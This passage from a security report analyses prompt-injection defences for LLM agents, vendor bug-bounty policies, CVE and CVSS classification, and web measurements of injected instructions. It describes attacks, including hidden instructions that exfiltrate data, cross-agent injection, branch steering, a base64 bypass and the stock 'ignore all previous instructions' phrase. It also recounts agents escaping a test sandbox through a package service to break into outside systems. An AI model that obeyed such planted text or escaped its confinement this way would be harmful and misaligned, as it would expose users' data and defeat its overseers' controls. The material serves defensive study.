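The more practical remedy is an explicit exception, where a program declares that one piece of untrusted data may count as trusted for one purpose, or that one secret may be released. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that uses such exceptions. On the banking tasks, it completed roughly twice as many runs as CaMeL with policies, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through an exception. Reviewers can at least find the exceptions, because they appear in the program.

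Labels can also miss leaks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the program skips that step, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the same secret. Garby and colleagues show how a program could use this to send an email only if a bank balance exceeds a certain sum. An outsider can't write the program and would need the planning model to produce one with the right structure, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than an easy attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* identifies a similar leak in plans whose next step depends on a model's answer.

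Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap when agents call other agents. They protected three agents separately with CaMeL and asked the first to send Julie a summary of some job applications. It fetched the data from a database agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the data, and the first agent correctly didn't act on it. But it pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent's planner treated the whole message as a user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to Julie.

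The fix is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter keep text from tools out of the instruction channel. In tests with AgentDojo's attacks, this reduced the average success rate to zero, from 12.9% with no defence and 0.2% with each agent protected separately. The small difference between 0.2% and zero matters because every remaining success had crossed between agents in this way, and attacks designed for that weakness would probably succeed much more often.

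### Permitted actions with harmful content

Even perfect labels and a perfect policy don't prevent every attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant decides in advance to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can change what the email says.

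Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked it to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction by paying what the file specified. The CaMeL paper treats the same case as one its system cannot prevent. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of information-flow control in general, because stopping the attack requires judging whether the file's contents are suspicious.

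When an agent operates a computer through its screen, an attacker can use what appears there to choose which of the planner's prepared steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their agent's plans included closing any cookie notice, so when they made an advertisement look like one, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Having a second model check the first made such attacks harder, but a specially altered image could mislead both models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that limits the requests an agent can send during each part of a task, but it leaves open how to check the meaning of free-form text inside a valid request.

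Established controls also apply to the false bank details that Copilot might pass on. Companies already defend against this fraud by paying only approved accounts and telephoning a supplier whose details seem to have changed. These controls don't depend on where the false details came from, so they work as well for an assistant's answer as for a forged letter.

### Is a robust model enough?

Some developers may still prefer to rely on the model, because models resist injection far better than they did in 2025 and a defence that halves the number of completed tasks is hard to justify. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, it resisted every attack. They warn against reading much into this result because they used a fixed set of attacks.

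*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers two replies. First, requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user has authorised will sometimes be wrong. Second, a model's behaviour can change from one run to the next, or when an attacker changes the wording, while a monitor applies the same rule each time.

The second reply is stronger than the first, because whoever writes a policy has to resolve the same ambiguity and may do it badly. But neither reply shows that every application needs something like CaMeL. The shop can tolerate an occasional wrongful refund because code caps the amount, though that cap is also a control outside the model.

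### Can a capable model break out?

The opposite objection is that limits outside the model will stop working as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. An incident in July 2026 made this objection hard to dismiss. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for installing software packages.

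That service did have internet access. The agents got it to send requests for them and used it to leave messages for one another. While looking for answers to the test, and with no human attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the principles explain the failure. Blocking direct connections left mediation incomplete, because the package service, in effect a confused deputy, could make connections on the agents' behalf. The service's shared storage violated information-flow control by letting data pass between sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart. And access meant for fetching packages let the agents reach much of the internet, which violated least privilege.

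This is a fair diagnosis, but almost any escape can count in hindsight as a failure of complete mediation, so a developer can't use the diagnosis to judge whether a sandbox that looks complete today really is. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. The position paper acknowledges that containment is hard to validate when it depends on large, general-purpose software. A small monitor built for one purpose is easier to check, but most agents need to install packages or browse the web, and each such service adds code that has to withstand attack.

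The incident also suggests that the model's own behaviour matters a good deal. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Neither measure guarantees safety, but a model that makes fewer attempts has fewer chances to escape the sandbox, and an early alert limits what an escaped agent can do.

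Explicit limits still have one advantage over training. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission never allows something the policy used to forbid, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may weaken it against another. OpenAI has since restricted internet access further and isolated its sandboxes more strictly. A company that also disconnected its package service from the internet would close that route for every model, however capable, but its agents could then install only packages that somebody had already copied in.

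## Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

A company can repair a sandbox or a policy check only after somebody, often an outside researcher, notices that it has failed. The company then has to decide whether the researcher's report describes a vulnerability. That decision is harder when the report concerns a model's behaviour, and the large AI companies have written different rules for making it.

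### How a report becomes a CVE

A researcher normally sends the company a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The company's security staff repeat the steps, work out what an attacker could gain, and assign a severity, which helps determine how soon engineers fix the flaw. Many companies also pay a reward, called a bug bounty. A CVE numbering authority, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, can then publish a record that lists the affected product, the CWE weakness type and usually a CVSS score.

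A company can pay for a vulnerability report or fix the flaw without publicly disclosing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to make three coding tools reveal API keys and other secrets. Anthropic paid Guan $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so people running older versions had no official warning. In March 2026, Anthropic also fixed a way around Claude Code's sandbox without assigning a CVE or mentioning it in the release notes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*.

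Many large software makers are CVE numbering authorities for their own products. Microsoft is one, so it judges reports about Copilot and decides whether to publish a CVE. A researcher who disagrees can take the dispute to the CVE Program. Sometimes another authority publishes a record against the maker's wishes, as Zero Day Initiative did for the Trax flaw in Transformers. Another authority can do this more easily for a library that anyone can download and test than for a service that runs only on the company's servers.

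### Where model behaviour fits badly

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that AI flaws are harder to classify, report and fix because they often exploit probabilistic systems and lie outside traditional threat models. Google (2025) warns in a paper on agent security that an agent may behave differently when it gets the same input twice. Security staff may therefore fail to reproduce an attack that worked for the researcher who reported it, even after several tries.

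The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. This threshold gives researchers a clear target, but it is a poor measure of danger. An email that hijacks one assistant in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker can send it to thousands of people.

Applying the threshold fairly also takes many runs, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many. Suppose the staff try each attack ten times and accept it if at least five attempts succeed. An attack that works 40% of the time would still have a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that works 60% of the time would have about a 17% chance of being rejected.

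A company can now publish a CVE for a hosted service, even though customers have no version to update. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Copilot's search page, has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft explains in the record that customers don't need to do anything and that it published the CVE for transparency.

A model-specific failure is harder to declare fixed than a conventional flaw, whose record can list the first safe version. Retraining might reduce how often a model obeys a hidden instruction from once in 20 attempts to once in 500, but there is no agreed rate low enough to close the report. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for excluding model safety issues from its bug bounty. According to TechTarget, the company said these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

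The company also has to work out whose flaw it is, because different parties may be responsible for the model, the application around it and the settings a customer chose. Copilot uses OpenAI's models, for example, but Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* directs researchers to report flaws in those models to OpenAI.

Anthropic's public bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, holds the user responsible for one risky setting, Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode. In this mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose the mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode also approves a fixed set of commands for moving, copying and deleting files in that folder. Holding the user responsible is fair if the user understands the setting, but someone who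 only wants fewer interruptions may not realise that an edited file can later run as a program.

### What the four companies accept

Microsoft rates prompt injection by its consequences. In its severity table for AI, an injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is critical if it requires no action from the victim and important if the victim has to click. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. It handles harmful content separately, without severity ratings. For example, it may investigate a reply about chemical weapons if the reply contains information that is not readily available.

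The Copilot bounty covers the consumer version and excludes injections that affect only the attacker. It also generally excludes kinds of flaw for which Microsoft is already working on a broad mitigation, so a researcher may get no bounty for a new and effective attack. A report can still qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy, or receive public credit if it leads to a fix.

How Microsoft classifies a Copilot flaw affects the reward. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", its category for prompt injection, but up to $30,000 for code injection or unsafe deserialization. If a report qualifies for several awards, the researcher gets the highest. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to look for a conventional flaw that a prompt injection can exploit, and Microsoft can often repair that flaw completely.

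SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. However, it accepts attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data without the user's approval or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. Prompt injection can do all of these, so Google probably excludes the technique on its own but pays for its effects. For example, a hidden instruction that made Gemini alter somebody's calendar could qualify, but one that only made it give a silly answer would earn nothing.

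Google directs complaints about content to the feedback button inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that feedback sent this way includes the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google (2023) accepted reports of system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

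OpenAI runs separate bounty programmes for security and safety, and its staff may move a report between them. Third-party prompt injection comes under the safety programme, which accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. An attack that sends a user's private data to a stranger is a security failure in the ordinary sense, but the label matters less if the right team receives the report and pays for it.

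Anthropic's public programme covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report to a separate address. The policy does not mention prompt injection or system prompts, so researchers have to guess whether a hijacked agent counts as a problem with the code or with the model's responses.

Anthropic's staff have found it difficult to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Johann Rehberger, who publishes as Wunderwuzzi, used prompt injection to make Claude read a user's private data, save it in the sandbox and upload it to his own Anthropic account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first classified the report as a model safety issue and later accepted that such reports were in scope. The second decision was right, because the attack also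 needed a gap in the network restrictions. The sandbox could reach Anthropic's file service, which accepted uploads to any account whose key the attacker supplied.

| Company | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Leaked system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted if it affects someone other than the attacker | Handled as a content issue, with no Copilot bounty | Not a vulnerability |
| Google | Accepted for effects such as a changed account or leaked data | Reported through product feedback | Accepted in 2023 only if the prompt held sensitive information |
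| OpenAI | Accepted if it reliably hijacks a victim's agent and does harm | Excluded, apart from private programmes | Not named, though leaks of proprietary information are covered |
| Anthropic | Not named, though a data-theft report was accepted | Excluded, apart from separate programmes | Not named |

OpenAI and Anthropic will pay for jailbreaks when the subject is dangerous and success is easy to define. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that consistently got past its safeguards across many topics. Defining success this way avoids arguments over whether a single rude or unhelpful reply deserves a reward.

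### John Russell's four Copilot reports

In January 2026 the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to the technology company TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt, bypassed a restriction on file types, and run commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code. HackingPassion, a security site, quotes Microsoft's reply that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

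Microsoft reasoned that Russell had not crossed a security boundary, because the effects were limited to the user's own session and he had neither reached anyone else's data nor gained extra privileges. Others defended the company, arguing that this kind of behaviour is a known limitation because language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, which suggested to him that Microsoft had failed to validate them properly.

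Russell's comparison is a good response to the claim that nothing can be done. If Claude refuses an input, Microsoft can probably make Copilot refuse it too, though other wordings might still work on both. But the comparison doesn't address Microsoft's main point, because a flaw that is easy to fix may not put anyone in danger.

Microsoft's case is strongest on the system prompt. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, does not treat exposure of a system prompt as a vulnerability in itself. The risk comes from secrets in the prompt, or from an application that relies on the prompt to enforce its rules. Nothing in TecnetOne's account suggests that Copilot's prompt contained secrets.

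The file restriction is harder to judge. Russell encoded a forbidden file in base64, which represents any file as letters, digits and a few symbols. Copilot accepted the result as text, and Russell rebuilt the original file inside the session. Getting around the restriction matters if Microsoft uses it to protect software that would mishandle such files, but a user gains little if the isolated environment can already hold a malicious file safely.

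By the same reasoning, running a command in Copilot's isolated environment does not by itself show that the isolation has failed, because the environment exists to run code. A vulnerability would be a way for the code to escape the environment, or to send out data that it shouldn't, as in one of the later ReLeak attacks.

Microsoft's position is weakest on indirect injection. Limiting an attack to "the user's own session" is reassuring when the user typed it, but an indirect injection can arrive in a file that somebody else wrote, and the person who opens that file is a victim, even if the harm is small. TecnetOne mentions another expert's example, in which invisible text in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash.

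Under Microsoft's rules, whether an indirect injection counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the researcher demonstrates. A hidden instruction that makes the model reveal its system prompt is not a vulnerability, but a similar instruction that makes it send an email can be a critical one. This saves Microsoft from investigating every odd reply. However, Microsoft may reject a report from a researcher who finds a way to control the model and stops there, even if an attacker could go further.

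### What the catalogues cover

The CVE rules that took effect in August 2024 apply the same test to AI products as to any other product. A flaw counts as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw that lets an attacker steal an email by hijacking an assistant clearly meets this test, but a jailbreak that produces an offensive joke does not, because it exposes no secret, changes no data and interrupts no service.

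Since late 2024, CWE has had a specific entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. Because the entry places the weakness in how the application constructs the prompt, it doesn't obviously cover a jailbreak against a bare model.

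The entry's title follows the pattern of CWE's entries for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which also refer to improper neutralisation. The entry is useful for labelling and counting prompt injection, as long as readers don't take the shared wording to mean that developers can fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

People also have to use the prompt injection label, CWE-1427. Microsoft filed SearchLeak under the much older CWE-77, command injection, so anyone who counted prompt injection by searching for CWE-1427 would miss it. The one-sentence description isn't much help either, since it mentions neither a language model's instructions nor a link. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42827 (GCVE-0-2026-42827)* reproduces another Copilot record from Microsoft with an identical description, and a reader could not tell from it how the two flaws differ.

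OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in LLM applications. Singh and colleagues matched each risk on the 2025 list to the closest CWE types.

| OWASP risk | Closest CWE types |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Cross-site scripting (79), SQL injection (89), code injection (94), command injection (77), LLM prompting (1427) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of sensitive information (200) |
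| Supply chain | Including functions from an untrusted source (829), downloading code without an integrity check (494) |
| Data and model poisoning | Insufficient checks that data is authentic (345), faulty signature checks (347) |
| Improper output handling | Faulty encoding of output (116), unsafe deserialization (502) |
| Excessive agency | Missing authorisation (862), missing authentication (306) |
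| System prompt leakage | Exposure of sensitive information (200) |
| Embedding weaknesses | Observable differences in behaviour (203) or timing (208) |
| Misinformation | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled resource use (400), excessive iteration (834) |

Nine of the ten risks have a match, but some matches are closer than others. Improper output handling has a close match, because running or displaying a model's output unsafely is an old software mistake. The match for poisoning is looser, because a valid signature doesn't rule out poisoned training data.

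Excessive agency means giving an agent more power than its task needs. Singh and colleagues match this to missing authorisation and missing authentication, but an agent may be authorised to do everything it does and still have more power than it needs. CWE-250, which covers running with unnecessary privileges, seems closer. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and an attacker who obtains them may be able to reconstruct the text. This attack only loosely resembles learning a secret by timing a program's responses.

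Singh and colleagues find no direct equivalent for misinformation, because it results from how models generate text rather than from a mistake in the code. A model can invent a court case even when every part of the application works as its programmers intended. The application's owner may be able to reduce the harm, for instance by checking citations against a database, but anyone reporting the problem has no established weakness type to put on the report.

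A company doesn't have to accept a report just because it matches a CWE type. Singh and colleagues match leaked system prompts to the CWE type for exposure of sensitive information, while Microsoft says such leaks aren't vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible if the CWE type applies only when a prompt contains something sensitive, but OWASP's name for the risk doesn't make that condition clear.

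### Why SearchLeak has two scores and a third rating

Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10 but labelled it critical. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the attack requires a user other than the attacker to take part, while the database's analysts judged that it does not. They agreed on every other input to the CVSS base score.

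For a flaw like this one, version 3.1 of CVSS adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for how much damage it does, then rounds up to one decimal place. The ease of attack is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*

The three fixed values after 8.22 mean that the attacker can work over the internet and needs no special conditions or login. *U* is 0.62 if a user has to take part and 0.85 if not.

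| | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| User has to take part | Yes | No |
| Ease of attack | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Damage | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Score after rounding up | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Microsoft's answer fits the attack better, because the victim had to click a link. The database's analysts added their score on 8 June, a week before The Hacker News described the attack. The public description at the time did not mention a click, which may explain their choice. However, Microsoft's scoring already indicated that a user had to take part.

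CVSS version 3.1 records only whether an attack requires user interaction, which is a poor fit for some attacks on assistants. The industry calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack, yet it worked only after the victim asked Copilot a question. Asking an ordinary question is part of using the product and gives the victim no chance to notice anything wrong, so treating it like clicking a stranger's link would understate the danger. CVSS version 4.0 handles such cases better because it distinguishes passive from active interaction.

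SearchLeak's critical label comes from Microsoft's own severity scale. On the CVSS scale, 6.5 is medium, 7.5 is high, and critical starts at 9.0. The label is odd even by Microsoft's rules, because its AI table rates an injection that steals another user's data after a click as important, one level below critical. Microsoft may instead have used its separate table for online services, where severity depends partly on how confidential the data is. That would fit its decision to file SearchLeak as command injection, but the published record contains no reason for the label.

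CVSS also has no way to record how often an attack on a model succeeds. The closest input is attack complexity, which has only two values. Microsoft and the database both chose "low" for SearchLeak, which means an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. An analyst could choose "high" if an injection worked only under conditions outside the attacker's control, and Microsoft's score would then fall from 6.5 to 5.3. That lower score would be the same whether the attack succeeded once in three attempts or once in three hundred.

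The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to Microsoft's record, finding no known exploitation, no way to automate the attack and only partial technical impact. The record also gives an EPSS score, which forecasts the likelihood of exploitation, of 0.5%. That forecast has little practical meaning for SearchLeak because Microsoft had already fixed the only vulnerable service. Customers needed to know whether anyone had used the attack before the fix. They had to rely largely on Microsoft, which reported that nobody had.

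## How misclassification leads teams to overlook or overstate risks

Companies that run LLM applications also have to classify the problems reported by their testers, customers and staff, and a wrong classification can misdirect their work. A team that thinks of its chatbot mainly as AI may test the model thoroughly but forget to test the login page. A team used to ordinary bugs may expect one patch to end prompt injection. Other teams report a harmless reply as a breach, or decide that an ordinary flaw is unfixable because a model is involved.

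### Testing the chatbot and missing the login page

McDonald's restaurants recruit through a site called McHire, where a chatbot named Olivia handles applicants. In 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, began investigating the site by trying prompt injection on Olivia. They found no such flaw, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. They then noticed a separate login page for staff of Paradox.ai, the company that provides McHire, and logged in with "123456" as both username and password.

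The test account, which Paradox.ai had created in 2019, gave Carroll and Curry administrator access to a test restaurant. A second flaw let them open other people's applications, including the applicants' chats with Olivia, by changing a record's number. Communications of the ACM identifies this flaw as an insecure direct object reference, which means that a site fetches a record by its number without checking whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

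It is unclear how Paradox.ai divided its testing, so the case doesn't prove that work on the chatbot took time away from work on the login page. But testing only the chatbot, Olivia, would have found nothing wrong. The remedies, which all predate chatbots, are deleting unused accounts, requiring a second login factor, and checking permissions every time someone requests a record.

The flaws in Lilli, McKinsey's assistant, were of the same kind. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that they were "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system". According to the timeline published by the startup CodeWall (2026), it reported the problem on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. Teams can fix ordinary flaws that quickly once the right people recognise them.

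IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) suggests that weak access control is common among organisations whose AI is attacked. IBM, which sells security products, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach. About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all the organisations studied said they used access controls on AI models and data, so around 60% of the whole group lacked them. The gap between 60% and 92% is large, but it can't show that missing controls caused the breaches.

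### Treating prompt injection as a bug to close

A team that does test its model may find that a hidden instruction works, add a filter that catches it, and close the ticket. David C advises telling security teams and whoever is accountable for the risk that some risk will remain whatever product they buy. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves and moves on from. This admission is more believable because it goes against Google's commercial interest in selling an assistant that reads people's email.

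Fixing a reported vulnerability may leave a similar one elsewhere in the same product. After Microsoft patched Reprompt in the consumer version of Copilot, instructions in a link still worked on the enterprise search page. The patch may have done exactly what its developers intended, but anyone who concluded from it that Copilot no longer followed instructions in links would have been wrong.

Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That seems right for an assistant that can do irreversible harm, but too harsh for one that can cause only small, capped losses. Recording the filter as a fix is a more serious mistake, because a developer who later reads that prompt injection is "resolved" may connect a more powerful tool to the same assistant.

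### What happened when AI tools tried to repair such flaws

Automated repair tools also tend to use filters. Ma and colleagues tested 20 pairings of a repair tool and a model, and every pairing did worse on flaws whose exploitation requires a model than on other flaws in LLM systems. The average success rates were 25.8% and about 36.6%, respectively.

The paper's summaries of this experiment don't all agree, and some are easy to misquote. Its introduction describes the gap of 10.8 percentage points as relative to conventional vulnerabilities, but in the results table the comparison group is the 75 LLM-system flaws that don't need a model. The description is defensible because most of those flaws work in conventional ways.

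A second figure, a 15.5-point gap with conventional software, has much weaker support. It appears to come from averaging seven published scores for some of the same pairings. Six are from SWE-bench, which tests whether a tool can resolve ordinary programming issues, few of which are security flaws. The abstract and the body also give different figures for how much more often flaws are critical when they need a model, although both figures are consistent with the underlying count of 21 critical flaws out of 41.

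The tools made 772 attempts to patch flaws that need a model, and 571 failed. In 102 of the failures, the tool produced no usable patch. Of the other 469 failed patches, 339 (72.3%) passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. The paper describes 72.3% as the average share of generated patches, but by its own counts, the share is about half of all 670 patches, including the 201 that worked.

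In 219 patching attempts, the software kept working but at least one form of the attack still succeeded. In another 120, the patch stopped the attack but broke something users needed. Many of these failures came from filtering the model's output. Human teams can also make this mistake, especially if they test only against the attack in the original report.

Part of the difference in success rates may come from the kinds of flaw involved. Before adjustment, the odds of a correct repair were about 42% lower for flaws that need a model. They were about 22% lower after Ma and colleagues adjusted for repair tool, programming language, severity and year together.

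### Reporting harmless behaviour as a breach

AI News (2026) reported in April that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", attributing the warning to Google researchers. But Google had searched an archive of web pages for hidden instructions, and had not observed any company's agents obeying them. It found mostly pranks, self-promotion, and site owners' instructions to AI readers. One page contained an invisible instruction for AI assistants to change their tone. A few pages had instructions meant to steal data or make an assistant delete all the files on a computer, but Google considered the deletion commands unlikely to work.

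Teams overstate risk when they mistake an attempted attack for a breach. A hostile instruction on a web page leads to a breach only if an agent reads it, obeys it, and has access to something worth protecting. A company's own testers can make the same mistake when they get a chatbot to recite its system prompt or say something silly and report this as a compromise. John Russell's report that Copilot would reveal its system prompt is a documented but disputed example.

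News reports can also mislabel ordinary intrusions as AI incidents. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, more than began with stolen credentials. The headline of Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) called all of these breaches AI-related. Verizon had invited the misreading by describing the 31% as vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". The company also says that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws faster, but that doesn't mean AI was used in every case or that any of the flaws were in AI software.

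Security staff who search their own logs for attacks can mistake writing about prompt injection for attempts at it. When Google searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, and it needed a model and then human reviewers to sort them. A company that raised an alarm for every such phrase would mostly be investigating employees who had read about the subject.

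### How much prompt injection is on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), is the largest academic measurement. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found about 3,300 more through two search engines for internet-connected systems.

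Much of this text is defensive. Roughly 4,000 of the injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify AI visitors, while about 1,500 are meant to improve someone's reputation. The most common template is an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers, which would spoil an automated scraper's work but steal nothing. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites.

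Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages containing injections. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received a version that preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A developer might therefore gain some protection by keeping some of the formatting in the pages a model reads, though an attacker who designed text for that format would probably succeed more often.

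Both studies searched for known phrases, so they would miss the most capable attacks. Some injections in Nasr and colleagues' tests read like ordinary prose, and no list of phrases would catch them. A search of public pages also cannot find malicious emails or shared documents, and Google's sample left out most social media.

Real attackers seem to be getting more interested in prompt injection. Google's count of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a base Google described as small and unsophisticated. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing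 tools for such attacks. It would be a mistake to dismiss the threat just because most early examples were jokes.

### Leaving an ordinary flaw unfixed because it involves AI

This error is the hardest to document because companies seldom publish their reasons for not fixing a flaw. The nearest public case is Johann Rehberger's report that Claude could be used to steal data, which Anthropic at first classified as a model safety issue. If Anthropic had kept that classification, it might have assigned the gap in the sandbox's network restrictions to people who work on the model's behaviour and can't change the network.

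Penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report what they find, give some idea of how often weaknesses found in AI applications stay unfixed. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* analyses more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations. Cobalt, which sells these tests and ran them, partnered with Cyentia on the report. In tests of AI applications, 32% of findings were rated high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Organisations had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test.

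The previous year, the figure was 21%, while Cobalt reported a rate of 69% for serious findings across all its tests. The data don't show why flaws were left unfixed, so they don't prove that teams write off AI flaws as hopeless. Some findings may have no complete fix. For others, the customer may depend on another company to change the model, or may have judged the harm too small to justify a fix. Many AI findings are also recent, so teams have had less time to deal with them.

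The rise in the fix rate from 21% to 38% suggests that many of the unfixed findings were fixable, unless testers began reporting easier problems. A breakdown by cause would settle the question. If most of the unfixed findings were missing permission checks, companies would be neglecting work they know how to do. If most were successful prompt injections, a low fix rate would be unsurprising, and it would matter more whether the companies had limited the damage.

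The flaws that Ma and colleagues studied are better evidence that a flaw can be fixed even when it involves a model. The software's developers wrote a patch for each of the 41 flaws that needed a model, and every patch repaired something in ordinary code. The tests can't show that every patch was complete, because Ma and colleagues kept a version of an attack only if the developers' patch blocked it. The tests would therefore have missed a hole like the one later found in Langroid's filter.

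### How intruders usually get in

Data from real intrusions help show how much attention prompt injection deserves compared with other threats. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated for clients in 2025. Verizon's report draws on a wider collection of breaches from the same year, and Cisco Talos (2026) describes the cases its responders handled in the first quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) reports Verizon's figure for stolen credentials.

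| Source | Leading ways in | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited vulnerabilities 32%, voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% | Incident response |
| Verizon | Exploited vulnerabilities 31%, stolen credentials 13% | Security services |
| Cisco Talos | Phishing, in over a third of cases where the route was known | Security products and incident response |

The companies rank intrusion routes differently because they see different victims and count routes differently, but none names prompt injection as a leading route. The full edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says the company doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

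These figures are useful for deciding where a typical company should spend most of its security budget, but less useful for judging the danger of prompt injection in a particular assistant. Few companies had given agents much authority by 2025, and investigators of network intrusions might never see an attack like EchoLeak, because it takes data from a hosted assistant without anyone breaking into the victim's network.

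IBM found that prompt injection incidents cost victims an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But only about 120 organisations in the study reported any AI-related breach, and they had suffered several kinds of attack, so the average for prompt injection may be based on a few dozen cases or fewer. IBM also found that AI-related breaches often had familiar root causes, such as compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and misconfigured cloud services.

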